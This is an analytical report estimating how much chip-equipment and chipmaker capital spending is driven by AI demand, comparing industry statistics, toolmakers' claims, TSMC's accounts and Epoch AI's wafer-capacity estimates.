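# How much chip-equipment and capital spending is driven by AI demand

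## What counts as AI-driven spending, and what the industry statistics show

Chipmakers spend well over $100 billion a year on the machines in their factories, and they also spend on the factories themselves. Some of that money pays for capacity to make AI accelerators and the memory that sits beside them. Accelerators are the chips that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs are another kind. The share of spending that goes to AI can only be estimated, because no official statistic separates it from the rest. Such a statistic would be hard to compile, since a single machine can work on phone processors and accelerators on the same day.

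Published figures for AI's part range from about a tenth to four fifths. They often divide different things by different things, so a percentage means little until both halves of the fraction have names. Three spending totals turn up as the lower half:

- Wafer-fab equipment (WFE) covers the machines that make chips on silicon wafers, such as lithography, deposition, etch and inspection tools. It leaves out most test and assembly equipment.
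- Total equipment sales are WFE plus test, assembly and packaging equipment.
- Capital expenditure, or capex, is a chipmaker's spending on equipment plus buildings, cleanrooms and other long-lived assets.

### From server orders to machine orders

Sales of chip-making equipment follow AI demand with a lag and out of proportion to it. When a cloud company wants more AI computing, it orders servers, which need accelerators. The firms that design accelerators, such as Nvidia, usually own no chip factories, so they order wafers from a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips to other firms' designs. For most accelerators, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. If TSMC has idle lines, it can fill the order with the tools it already has. It needs new machines only when wafer starts (the number of wafers that enter production in a period) come close to its plants' capacity. A lack of floor space can add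 to the lag. On the January 2026 earnings call of the American toolmaker Lam Research, reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *“American version of ASML” performance skyrockets! Lam Research conference call* (2026), executives described a shortage of cleanrooms as the main limit on how many tools customers could take that year.

Most of the money goes to leading-edge logic, meaning processors made on the most advanced processes. Foundry and logic customers account for 65% of the 2025 system sales of the five largest toolmakers, according to Counterpoint Research's *WFE Revenue Up 12 percentage YoY in 2025* (2026). The number of wafers explains only part of that share. The newest generation of processes, at 2 nanometres, changes the shape of the transistor and moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Both changes add manufacturing steps, so a chipmaker needs more machines to produce the same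 number of wafers.

Memory is the other large category of AI-driven spending. DRAM is a computer's fast working memory, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM placed beside the accelerator. AI servers also use a good deal of ordinary DRAM. In HBM4, the generation due in 2026, the chip at the bottom of the stack switches from a DRAM process to a logic process, according to Counterpoint Research. Part of the spending on HBM will therefore show up as spending on logic.

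Advanced packaging joins several chips in one package. The main kind for AI accelerators is TSMC's CoWoS, which joins the logic chip to its HBM. Spending on packaging equipment is modest, although packaging gets a lot of attention as a bottleneck. Lam has estimated it at a mid-single-digit percentage of equipment spending on foundry and logic, which would be roughly $3 billion for 2025, and expects that share to rise. Packaging can also be reported within other categories. For example, Applied Materials' *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) includes HBM packaging in the company's DRAM revenue.

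The last step is testing, and a package that combines an expensive processor with several memory stacks needs more of it than a simple chip. Sales of test equipment rose 55% in 2025, which the industry's trade association, SEMI (2026), attributed to the performance and testing demands of AI devices and HBM.

AI also drives smaller amounts of equipment spending outside logic, DRAM, packaging and test, which estimates limited to those categories miss. AI servers store data on drives made of NAND, a type of memory chip that is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents without power. Lam estimates that every two to three million accelerators sold add a percentage point to the growth in demand for NAND capacity. Applied Materials also sees AI-related orders from makers of power and optical chips.

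### Three meanings of "driven by AI"

Suppose equipment sales rise from $100 billion to $112 billion in a year, and the part that serves AI rises from $15 billion to $24 billion. AI then accounts for 21% of total sales but 75% of the growth, because $9 billion of the $12 billion increase came from AI. Both figures are correct, and a headline writer could call either one the part of spending "driven by AI".

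If AI demand disappeared, spending could fall by more or less than the $24 billion AI share. TSMC would still have built 2-nanometre lines for phone processors, though perhaps fewer and later. Chipmakers would also move money between products. Lam's finance chief said memory makers were putting DRAM somewhat ahead of NAND because DRAM earned them more, so without AI some of the DRAM budget might have gone into NAND. Both effects would make the drop smaller than the AI share. The drop could be larger if profits from AI chips are paying for factories that serve other customers. Nobody can observe what spending would be without AI demand, and it cannot be worked out from sales statistics.

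Some industry figures that could be mistaken for AI's share of equipment spending are shares of growth. *Semiconductor CAPEX and Capacity Outlook* (Manocha, 2025), a slide deck by SEMI's chief executive, attributes about half of the growth in chip sales until 2030 to generative AI. Despite its title, it gives no figure for AI's share of equipment spending. Applied Materials' figure of around 80% is also a share of growth, in this case growth in WFE spending.

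AI's share of spending on wafer fab equipment (WFE) depends on which devices are counted. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, attributed about 15% of WFE to AI servers and about another 15% to PCs and smartphones with AI functions, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *TOELY Q2 2025 Earnings Call*. Including those PCs and smartphones doubles the AI share to about 30%.

### What SEMI counted from 2023 to 2025

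SEMI's figures are the closest the industry has to a complete count of equipment sales. Equipment makers in SEMI and its Japanese counterpart submit their monthly billings, which SEMI adds up. According to a footnote in SEMI's mid-2024 forecast, the total includes only new wafer-fab, test, and assembly and packaging equipment, and excludes the machines that make blank wafers (SEMI, 2024).

| US$ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
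|---|---|---|---|
| Total equipment sales | 106.3 | 117.1 | 135.1 |
| WFE | 96 | 104.3 | 116.9 |
| WFE for foundry and logic | 58.6* | 60.7* | 65.6* |
| WFE for DRAM | 13.9* | 19.5 | 27.9* |
| WFE for NAND | 9.2* | 9.6* | 10.6* |
| Test equipment | 6.2* | 7.5* | 11.7* |
| Assembly and packaging equipment | 4.0* | 5.0* | 6.1* |
| Sales to China | 36.6 | 49.6 | 49.3 |
| Sales to Taiwan | 19.6 | 16.6 | 31.5 |
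| Sales to Korea | 19.9 | 20.5 | 25.8 |

*Starred figures follow from the dollar amounts and growth rates that SEMI published. The three kinds of WFE do not add up to the WFE total, because SEMI's releases leave a remainder of $13 billion to $15 billion a year unassigned.*

The 2023 statistics show hardly any sign of an AI boom. SEMI (2024) reported that total chip-equipment sales slipped 1.3%, with test equipment down 17% and assembly and packaging equipment down 30%. Purchases in China kept the total from falling further, growing 29% and reaching 34% of the world total.

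China mattered even more in 2024. SEMI (2025) reported in its annual count that Chinese purchases rose by $13.0 billion and world sales by only $10.8 billion, so sales to everyone else fell by about $2 billion. SEMI attributed the Chinese surge to aggressive expansion and government programmes to raise domestic chip production. Sales to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's accelerators, fell 16%. AI was already increasing demand in part of the market, as sales of DRAM tools rose 40%, according to the mid-year forecast from SEMI (2025), and sales of test and packaging equipment recovered. In its year-end forecast, SEMI (2024) named both HBM and China as reasons for raising its estimate, and in its third-quarter count, SEMI (2024) cited AI alongside "production of mature technologies". Taguhi Yeghoyan of the market researcher Yole Group said in DQIndia's *WFE market to hit $184 billion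 by 2030 for equipment and services* that geopolitics governs equipment purchases more than demand for the end products does.

China accounted for 42% of total equipment sales in 2024, mostly for reasons specific to China, so it is hard to argue that AI drove most of that year's spending. Sales outside China can't all be counted as AI-driven either, since a good deal of that spending has nothing to do with AI, and some Chinese purchases do go into advanced capacity.

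The pattern reversed in 2025. China's purchases were flat, while sales to the rest of the world grew by about 27% and sales to Taiwan nearly doubled. Of the $18 billion rise in total equipment sales, DRAM tools accounted for roughly $8.4 billion, foundry and logic tools for $4.9 billion and test equipment for $4.2 billion. AI spending should appear in these areas, and the timing is consistent with AI demand. Growth has since accelerated, with billings in the third quarter of 2026 up 45% on a year earlier, according to SEMI (2026).

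### A ceiling of about 80%

SEMI sorts these sales by type of equipment, type of chip and region, but not by end use. Its other count, which starts from the buyers, doesn't sort spending by end use either. *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (Dieseldorff and Yang, 2026) follows 424 factories and production lines individually and breaks the spending down by product type, process and region. Such data can supply at most an upper limit on AI-driven spending.

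Foundry, logic and DRAM tools made up 80% of WFE sales in 2025, so AI's share through these two routes could have reached 80% only if every one of those tools served AI. In July 2026, SEMI (2026) forecast 2026 sales and their growth rates, and dividing each sales figure by one plus its growth rate gives 2025 sales. Foundry and logic sales were $78.0 billion ÷ 1.189, or $65.6 billion, and DRAM sales were $38.8 billion ÷ 1.390, or $27.9 billion. Together they made up $93.5 billion of the $116.9 billion of WFE.

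Not all of the $93.5 billion served AI, since it includes tools for phone and PC processors, ordinary server chips, the DRAM in phones and laptops, and the older processes that make chips for cars and appliances. In its December 2025 forecast, SEMI (2025) listed premium mobile processors alongside AI accelerators as a reason for adding logic capacity, and noted that Chinese chipmakers were still building at mature processes. Subtracting all $49.3 billion of China's purchases from the numerator would lower the ceiling on AI's share to 38%. That subtracts too much, because some of those purchases were NAND, test or other equipment that was never in the $93.5 billion, and some did serve AI, but it gives a rough idea of how far the ceiling could overstate AI's share.

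The same sum gives about 76% for 2023 and 77% for 2024. The figure was already that high in 2023, when sales to Taiwan and Korea were falling, so it mostly reflects what chip factories normally buy.

The ceiling could also be too low, because it leaves out NAND tools. Counting all of them as AI-driven would raise it to 89% of WFE. Counting all test and packaging equipment, along with logic and DRAM tools, gives 82% of total equipment sales. The split by chip type is also uncertain. In mid-December 2025, SEMI expected that year's sales to be $22.5 billion for DRAM tools and $14.0 billion for NAND tools, but its later figures imply $27.9 billion and $10.6 billion. The method doesn't usefully limit AI's share of WFE growth. Foundry, logic and DRAM tool sales rose by $13.3 billion in 2025, more than the $12.6 billion rise in total WFE, so the ceiling is 100%.

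### Rival totals for 2025

Estimates of total spending on wafer fab equipment (WFE) differ, so AI's share depends on which one is used. Lam put 2025 WFE at close to $110 billion, Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) puts it at $129 billion, and Counterpoint Research puts it at $143 billion. The table shows an arbitrary $30 billion of AI-driven spending as a share of each total.

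| Source | 2025 total, US$ billion | What it covers | $30 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | about 110 | WFE, the company's own estimate | 27% |
| SEMI | 116.9 | WFE: wafer processing, mask and fab-facilities equipment | 26% |
| Yole Group | 129 | WFE, including wafer thinning and bonding | 23% |
| SEMI | 135.1 | Total equipment sales | 22% |
| Counterpoint Research | 143 | Vendors' revenue, including services and test equipment | 21% |

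Counterpoint Research's figure is the easiest to explain. It includes vendors' revenue from services as well as new machines, and it counts test equipment as WFE, according to the scope note in *Wafer Fab Equipment Manufacturers’ Full-year 2025 Performance and 2026 Outlook* (Rao, 2026). SEMI valued test equipment at $11.7 billion. Services could easily account for the rest of the gap, since Lam's customer-support business alone brought in $7.2 billion of the company's $20.6 billion revenue in 2025.

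Yole Group's extra $12 billion is harder to explain. Its list of tools includes machines for thinning and bonding wafers, some of which SEMI may class as packaging equipment. Yole also analyses service revenue, but seemingly as a separate item. Lam did not say on the call what its figure covers. Estimates for all chip-making equipment agree more closely. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* gives a total of $136.2 billion, within 1% of SEMI's $135.1 billion.

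Percentages can mislead when the numerator and denominator come from different sources. SEMI's $93.5 billion of foundry, logic and DRAM tools is 80% of SEMI's WFE total, 85% of Lam's and 65% of Counterpoint Research's. The 65% is wrong because Counterpoint's total includes services and test equipment, which the $93.5 billion leaves out. Even so, the highest total is only 1.3 times the lowest, which is enough to turn 21% into 27% but not 10% into 80%. Most of the disagreement therefore has to come from what each source counts as AI, and from shares of growth being mistaken for shares of the total.

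## What the equipment makers say

Equipment makers discuss factory plans with chipmakers well before the money is spent, and some have given figures for AI demand. These figures measure different things. Tokyo Electron has given AI's share of its own sales, and Applied Materials has given AI's share of wafer starts and of market growth, but ASML has not given a share.

### Tokyo Electron's 15%, 30% and 40%

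Tokyo Electron, which sells etching, deposition and other chipmaking tools, comes closest to a direct answer. In late 2024 it expected AI to account for 30% of its wafer fabrication equipment sales in the year to March 2025, double the previous year's share, and it aimed for about 40% the following year, according to ARPU's *Tokyo Electron Shifts Focus to AI as China Slowdown Looms*.

Tokyo Electron's AI figure covers tools for making advanced chips for PCs and smartphones with AI functions as well as for AI servers, according to TrendForce's *Tokyo Electron Sees AI-Driven Sales Hitting 40% by FY2026, Offsetting China Slowdown* (2025), which draws on a Nikkei interview with the finance chief, Hiroshi Kawamoto. If the company's own sales split evenly between servers and personal devices, as it estimated for the whole WFE market, servers would make up only half of the 30%. They may make up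 more, since ARPU describes makers of AI-server chips as the main source of the 30%.

The claim is weaker for PCs and phones. On Tokyo Electron's May 2025 earnings call (*TOELY Q4 2025 Earnings Call*), chief executive Toshiki Kawai said he expected on-device AI to raise demand for advanced chips. He also expected people to replace PCs because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10, and to replace devices with worn-out batteries. A new laptop bought for either reason will probably have AI functions, so spending on the tools used to make its processor counts as AI-driven, even though AI didn't prompt the purchase.

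| Year to March | AI share | Divided by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 15% | WFE sales | Estimate for a finished year |
| 2025 | 30% | WFE sales | Forecast, late 2024 |
| 2026 | about 40% | WFE sales | Target, late 2024 |
| 2026 | over 30% | Total sales | Forecast, December 2025 |
| 2027 | nearly 40% | Total sales | Forecast, December 2025 |

The denominator changes halfway down the table, which matters because about a quarter of Tokyo Electron's sales are parts, service, used equipment and modifications. "WFE sales" should mean new machines only, but reports of the target use the terms loosely. *TEL targets 40% AI equipment revenue amid waning China demand*, for example, describes the same 40% as a share of revenue.

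The yen figures don't settle whether the company measured AI's share against total sales or against sales of new machines. Tsai and Li's *TEL CEO* gives AI revenue of ¥275 billion for 2023, which is 15% of total sales of about ¥1,831 billion in the year to March 2024. (ARPU puts the same ¥275 billion a year later, when it would be only 11% of sales, too low to fit the 30%.) For the year to March 2025, Alpha Spread's *Strong AI Demand Drives Growth at Tokyo Electron* gives AI-related sales of more than ¥600 billion out of an expected ¥2.4 trillion. That is about 25% of total sales, but 32% of the company's eventual new-machine sales of ¥1,893 billion. The "doubling" from 15% to 30% may therefore compare a share of total sales with a share of new-machine sales. Measured against total sales in both years, the share would rise from 15% to somewhat over 25%.

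Whether the company met its 40% target depends on the same ambiguity. In December 2025, Kawamoto expected AI to exceed 30% of total sales in what TrendForce calls fiscal 2025 and to approach 40% the year after. Tokyo Electron uses "fiscal 2025" for the year to March 2025, but TrendForce seems to mean the year to March 2026, because it gives China's share for the period as about 35%. Envalith's *Tokyo Electron Limited Full-Year Earnings Call Flash Report* (2026) gives China's actual share in the year to March 2026 as 34.1%. Taken at face value, Kawamoto's forecast means the target slipped by a year.

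The better reading is still that the company slipped on its late-2024 target, which came with a projection that AI revenue could exceed ¥1 trillion. That would have been about 40% of the ¥2,443.5 billion in total sales for the year to March 2026, but AI revenue was only 30%, or ¥733 billion. The company may have hit its target if "WFE sales" is read strictly to exclude parts and services, because ¥733 billion is 40% of the remaining ¥1,817.5 billion.

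The latest figure for AI's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue is about 30%, for April to June 2026. The figure is weak because its source, DoNews' *东京电子2027财年Q1营收增33.3%，AI驱动业绩超预期* (2026), carries a notice that an AI model generated it. In October 2026 the company forecast an 87% jump in operating profit. Reuters' *Tokyo Electron sees robust profit growth amid jitters over AI returns* (2026) linked the forecast to the AI boom but didn't give AI's share of sales.

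### A tighter ceiling from the same company

Tokyo Electron's view of the whole market is arguably more useful than its AI percentages. On the May 2025 call, Kawai divided WFE spending by type of chip and listed China as a separate category.

| Share of WFE spending | 2024 | 2025 (forecast in May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| High-end logic outside China | 20% | 20% |
| DRAM outside China | 17% | 20% |
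| NAND outside China | about 5% | 10% |
| Other, including image sensors | 13% | 15% |
| China, all types | about 45% | about 35% |

High-end logic and DRAM outside China add up to 37% of WFE in 2024 and 40% in 2025. These totals are ceilings on AI's share through those two routes. The 2025 ceiling is half the 80% from SEMI's categories, mainly because it excludes mature processes and Chinese factories. Also on the call, the head of investor relations put the split between advanced and mature processes at 40/60 in 2024 and 50/50 in 2025, which is consistent with the lower ceiling.

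The lower ceiling omits AI-related purchases in China, NAND tools and the wafer-level packaging that Kawai placed under "other", but it includes a lot of spending on tools for phone and PC chips. If AI servers and AI-capable devices together took 30% of WFE, they would make up at least three quarters of the spending under this ceiling. That is plausible only if most premium phones and PCs count as AI devices.

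### Applied Materials: a share of wafers and a share of growth

Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker, said in November 2025 that AI data centres accounted for about 15% of wafer starts in leading-edge logic and DRAM, and that these wafer starts were growing at a mid-30s percentage rate a year. The 15% is an estimate for the whole industry, so it doesn't depend on what Applied itself sells. Unlike Tokyo Electron's figure, it excludes AI phones and PCs from the numerator and mature logic and NAND from the denominator.

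The simplest way to convert a share of wafers into a share of spending is to assume that every leading-edge wafer requires the same spending on tools. AI data centres would then account for 15% of chipmakers' equipment spending on leading-edge logic and DRAM. If that spending is 40% of WFE, as in Tokyo Electron's breakdown, AI's share of all WFE is 6%. If it is 80%, as in SEMI's much broader category, AI's share is 12%. This kind of reasoning can produce low estimates of around a tenth.

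The assumption probably makes the result too low, because wafer starts measure current production and chipmakers buy many of their machines to expand it. If a chipmaker produces 100 leading-edge wafers, 15 of them for AI, then 35% annual growth in AI wafers adds about five. If total output rises to 108 that year, AI accounts for roughly two thirds of the extra wafers but still less than a fifth of production. However, chipmakers also buy new tools to convert a line from one process generation to the next, even if output stays flat, and phone processors are among the products that move to the new process.

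Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, said in 2026 that about 80% of the year's growth in WFE came from AI-driven areas. SEMI expects WFE to rise from $116.9 billion in 2025 to $143.9 billion in 2026, an increase of $27.0 billion. Eighty per cent of that increase is $21.6 billion, or 15% of the 2026 total.

AI's share of total WFE spending in 2026 also depends on how much of the 2025 spending was already for AI. If AI accounted for 15% of WFE in 2025 and the entire $21.6 billion increase served AI, its share in 2026 would be 27%. If its 2025 share was 30%, the 2026 share would be 39%.

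The second condition is the doubtful one, because AI-driven areas also make chips for phones and PCs, so growth in those areas is not the same as growth in AI demand. SEMI's July 2026 forecast shows spending on foundry, logic and DRAM tools rising by $23.3 billion, 86% of the total increase. Anyone could therefore get close to Dickerson's 80% by labelling nearly all of that growth AI-driven, without knowing what the chips are for. He may have a better basis for his figure, but it is hard to treat it as independent evidence about end uses.

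The figure 15% has now appeared four times: as AI's share of Tokyo Electron's sales, AI servers' share of the WFE market, AI data centres' share of leading-edge wafer starts, and the added spending in this calculation. The match is a coincidence, so none of these figures is evidence for another.

### ASML: orders, but no percentage

ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, does not say what percentage of its sales is driven by AI, either in its 2025 results or in the accompanying interview with its executives. It does report that sales of its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) to print the finest patterns, rose 39% in 2025. Chipmakers use EUV for leading-edge logic and advanced DRAM, where AI spending should appear.

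ASML's sales shifted towards more expensive machines. Its total sales rose 16% to €32.7 billion while the number of new lithography machines it sold fell from 380 to 300 (ASML, 2026). Excluding service and upgrades, sales rose about 12%.

EUV sales would be a poor measure of AI spending, though. In the interview published by ASML, chief executive Christophe Fouquet said that logic customers were moving from 4-nanometre to 3-nanometre processes, and that 2-nanometre production would grow to serve mobile devices as well as high-performance computing. He also said DRAM makers were using EUV for more layers of each chip. These changes increase EUV spending per wafer, whether the chips are for phones or data centres.

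ASML's order book shows AI's influence more clearly. Bookings rose from €5.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to €13.2 billion in the fourth, of which €7.4 billion was for EUV. ASML's executives attributed the increase mainly to customers' growing confidence that AI demand would last. The year-end backlog of €38.8 billion exceeded sales for the year. Much of the spending that chipmakers committed to in late 2025 in response to AI will therefore appear in sales figures for 2026 or later.

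### Why packaging revenue captures so little

Sales of tools with a more obvious link to AI, such as the bonders used to stack HBM, could in principle provide a minimum for AI-driven spending, but it would be very low. Tokyo Electron's bonder sales tripled in two years but reached only about ¥30 billion in the year to March 2025, or 1.2% of its total sales.

HBM had a much larger effect on sales of tools that look like ordinary DRAM equipment. Tokyo Electron's new-machine sales to DRAM customers grew 59% that year to about ¥587 billion, or 31% of its total new-machine sales. The company attributed the growth to investment in advanced technologies such as HBM. Some of it may have come from Chinese investment in DRAM, which Kawamoto said on the same call was now falling.

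Even with a broader definition of packaging, an estimate of AI's share based on packaging revenue would miss most AI-driven equipment spending. Envalith puts Tokyo Electron's advanced packaging revenue at about ¥200 billion for the year to March 2026, which is 8% of total sales and at most 27% of the AI revenue implied by Kawamoto's forecast. That category appears to include probers, machines that test chips while they are still on the wafer, and not all of it necessarily serves AI. Lam's estimate of roughly $3 billion for the whole industry relates packaging to foundry and logic spending alone, so the two figures don't cover the same thing.

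### How far the suppliers can be trusted

A toolmaker knows which factory bought a machine and usually which process it is for. It doesn't know which wafers the factory later runs through the machine, and the split between phone processors and AI accelerators can change after the sale. Suppliers therefore have to infer AI's share of their sales from who their customers are, which processes the tools are for, and what customers tell them. The share is less uncertain for equipment dedicated to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than for logic tools.

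The suppliers also benefit from attributing sales to AI. When Tokyo Electron set its 40% target, its share price had fallen about 40% from its peak, mostly over worries about China, as ARPU noted. The target was part of an argument that AI would make up for lost Chinese sales. That doesn't make the argument false, but the company had a strong incentive to define AI broadly, and it did so by including phones and PCs. Applied has a similar incentive. When it reported record annual revenue of $34.45 billion in November 2026, Dickerson said that AI was driving strong additional chip demand and that the company was well placed for years of growth, according to *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑* (권, 2026).

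Press reports can exaggerate the claims further. Tsai and Li report Tokyo Electron's forecast that AI-related chips will drive 70% of the semiconductor market's growth to 2030, but in their headline AI dominates 70% of the market itself.

The AI share of one company's sales, even if accurate, may differ from the industry's. DRAM was 31% of Tokyo Electron's new-machine sales in the year to March 2025, compared with about 19% of WFE in 2024 by SEMI's count. A boom in HBM therefore raises Tokyo Electron's AI share by more than the market's. A large Chinese business lowers a company's AI share, so a fall in Chinese orders raises it even if AI sales don't grow. Of the figures here, only those for the whole market, such as Applied's figure of 15% of wafer starts, avoid this problem.

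However, suppliers hear about capacity plans before almost anyone else. ASML's orders jumped months before the corresponding machines could appear in industry sales. Envalith reported that by April 2026, Tokyo Electron's customers were placing extra orders for AI servers and asking for earlier delivery. In October, on a day when investors were selling technology shares, Kawamoto told reporters that conversations with customers showed no sign of a slowdown.

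Good access has not made the equipment makers' forecasts reliable. In May 2025 Tokyo Electron expected WFE to stay flat that year at about $110 billion, but SEMI later reported 12% growth. Tokyo Electron also forecast ¥2.6 trillion for its own sales in the year to March 2026, and actual sales were 6% lower. In December 2025 Kawamoto still thought large investments in new DRAM equipment were unlikely before the second half of 2026. The equipment makers' reports of existing orders deserve more weight than their AI percentages, which combine those orders with guesses about what the chips will be used for.

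## What chip production and chipmakers' capex imply

Another way to estimate AI's share is to count chips. Multiplying the number of accelerators sold by the silicon, memory and packaging in each gives the factory capacity that AI uses. Converting that capacity into spending is harder.

### How much capacity accelerators use

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, did this count for accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It inferred unit sales mostly from company revenue and estimated prices. For Nvidia and AMD, it added unsold inventory, since those chips used factory capacity too. It then shifted each chip's consumption back two to four months, to when production took place.

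To estimate how many wafers are needed, Epoch divides the number of chips by the number of good chips per wafer. In a hypothetical example, if 60 chips fit on a wafer, 70% of them work and 95% of those survive packaging, one wafer yields about 40 accelerators, and a million accelerators need about 25,000 wafers. Similar calculations give the number of packaging wafers and the amount of HBM needed.

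The denominators are estimates as well. Epoch estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's published revenue for each process generation by assumed wafer prices of around $20,000 at 3 nm and $17,500 at 5 nm. It then scales up the result, assuming that TSMC has about 90% of world capacity at these nodes. For CoWoS it relies on analysts' estimates of monthly capacity, and for HBM on Micron's estimate that the market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025.

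Epoch found that the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and over 90% of HBM supply by value in 2025, but only about 12% of 3 to 5 nm logic production. The fuller model behind Epoch AI's online data explorer gives slightly lower shares of 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic. The model's logic share for 2024 is 7.1%, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives about 11% for both years. The growth calculation below therefore depends on which estimates are used.

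Epoch accounts for uncertainty by running the model thousands of times with different yields, prices and delays. This can't correct for what the model leaves out, which Epoch AI notes includes accelerators from Huawei, Microsoft and Meta. The model also omits the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI data centres. It assumes a fixed wafer price, so it would overcount wafers if TSMC's average price rose.

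Two comparisons suggest 12% is on the low side for logic. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast that AI processors would use 688,000 wafers that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025*. That is 18% of the 3.83 million wafers in Epoch's fuller model. Morgan Stanley covered more companies, but most of the gap comes from Nvidia, which accounts for 535,000 wafers in the forecast and about 283,000 based on Epoch's shares. The forecast may have been too high.

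The other comparison uses TSMC's own accounts. AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its $122 billion revenue in 2025, according to TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). At 18%, that is $22 billion. Subtracting the $8.3 billion that Epoch estimates for CoWoS leaves $13.7 billion, or 22% of TSMC's revenue from 3 and 5 nm wafers. If all of TSMC's packaging revenue (a little over 10% of its total) came from accelerators, that share would be about 15%. Both figures are shares of revenue, and AI customers may pay more per wafer, so they make a logic share in the mid-teens plausible without refuting Epoch's estimate.

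### Why CoWoS adds so little

AI's near-total share of CoWoS adds little to its share of all equipment spending, because packaging tools are cheap compared with the tools that make the chips. If AI accounts for 90% of the roughly $3 billion that Lam estimated for packaging, that is $2.7 billion, or 2.3% of SEMI's 2025 WFE total. If AI's share of packaging were only 50%, its share of WFE would be about one percentage point lower. Ten per cent of DRAM equipment spending is as much as AI's entire share of packaging spending.

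CoWoS was still a bottleneck. Epoch estimates that the four designers used almost all of the capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. But TSMC could relieve the shortage fairly cheaply. Monthly capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to the analysts' figures that Epoch uses. TSMC budgeted 10% to 20% of its 2025 capex, or $4 billion to $8 billion, for packaging, testing, mask-making and "others" combined.

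### TSMC's capex

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, US$ billion | 30.45 | 29.8 | 40.9 |
| Revenue, US$ billion | 69.3 | about 90 | 122 |
| AI accelerators' share of revenue | 6–7%* | mid-teens | high-teens |

*The starred figure follows from TrendForce's report that accelerator revenue tripled in 2024. The other 2023 figures come from TSMC (2024).*

About 70% of TSMC's 2025 budget went to advanced processes and 10% to 20% to specialty processes, according to Stock Alarm's transcript of the company's October 2025 earnings call. The advanced share comes to about $29 billion, which includes buildings as well as tools. TSMC counts 7 nm and below as advanced when it reports revenue. The budget doesn't separate capacity for accelerators from capacity for phone chips.

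TSMC's accelerator revenue tripled in 2024 while its capex fell slightly. The company could do this partly because it had spare capacity after its wafer shipments fell 21% in 2023. Capex rose by $11.1 billion in 2025 because, TSMC said, it expected growth in later years. In July 2026 the company raised its 2026 capex budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, citing demand from AI agents among other things, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). It left the budget unchanged in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

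Multiplying TSMC's 2025 capex by accelerators' 18% share of its revenue gives $7.4 billion for AI. That is probably too low, because TSMC builds capacity for future demand. Accelerators supplied about a quarter of its revenue growth in 2025. In January 2026, TSMC forecast that from 2024 to 2029 accelerator revenue would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year and total revenue by about 25% a year. If accelerator revenue grows 56% a year, it would supply around 60% of total revenue growth over those five years. If TSMC bought tools in 2025 with that growth in mind, AI's share of its spending on new capacity could be far above 18%.

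A broader definition gives a higher figure, even without a forecast. TSMC's high-performance computing segment supplied roughly three quarters of the company's revenue growth in 2025, but the segment includes PC and game-console processors. TSMC's accelerator category, however, leaves out networking chips, which chief executive C.C. Wei described as related to AI.

### HBM and the memory makers

Company capex is a poor guide to HBM spending. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM, but they also make ordinary DRAM and NAND, and Samsung runs a foundry. HBM and ordinary DRAM are made with many of the same tools, so wafer starts are a better guide than total capex.

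HBM took about 15% of DRAM wafer starts as of March 2026, according to Applied Materials' finance chief, Brice Hill, in MarketBeat's *Applied Materials CFO*. This is a share of all DRAM wafers, whereas Applied's earlier 15% figure covered leading-edge logic and DRAM together.

Hill said HBM needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. Each chip in the stack loses space to vertical connections and a much wider data interface. Stacking also lowers yield. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of being good, only 89% of stacks work. At three times the area per bit, HBM made on 15% of DRAM wafers supplies under 6% of DRAM bits, so modest growth in HBM output requires a lot of new wafer capacity.

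In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) also put the ratio at about three and expect it to approach four with HBM4. They write that HBM absorbs most of the new DRAM wafer capacity. That makes HBM's share of DRAM investment much higher than 15%, even before counting the ordinary DRAM in AI servers. Nvidia's next generation of servers has 1,536 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM per central processor, up from 512.

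Stacking adds about 19 steps, but the equipment for it is again a small part of spending. Hill said the initial build-out of HBM equipment in 2024 was about $700 million, apparently referring to Applied's own sales, and that 2025 was a little lower.

It's also hard to say why a memory maker bought DRAM tools. HBM production has taken wafers from ordinary DRAM, whose price has risen sharply. A memory maker that adds ordinary DRAM capacity for phones may be responding to a shortage that AI created. A count by end use would assign those tools to phones, but the memory maker might not have bought them without AI.

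### From a share of capacity to a share of new capacity

As with Applied's wafer figures, AI can take a much larger part of new capacity than of current production.

If AI's share of wafer starts goes from s0 to s1 while capacity grows by g, then:

**AI's share of added capacity = (s1 × (1 + g) − s0) ÷ g**

For example, if AI's share of capacity rises from 12% to 15% while total capacity grows from 100 wafers to 110, AI's use rises from 12 wafers to 16.5, which is 45% of the added capacity. That percentage is very sensitive to capacity growth. If capacity grows by 30% instead, with the same two shares, AI takes only 25% of the addition. When total capacity is growing quickly, other customers must also be taking much of the increase, unless AI's share of the total jumps.

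Epoch's data cover a year of fast growth. In its fuller model, output of 3 to 5 nm wafers rose 53% in 2025, while the four designers' share rose from 7.1% to 10%. With those figures, the formula attributes just 15% of the added output to them. If their share is set at 11% in both years, they account for 11% of the added output, because a constant share means that AI grew at the same pace as everything else.

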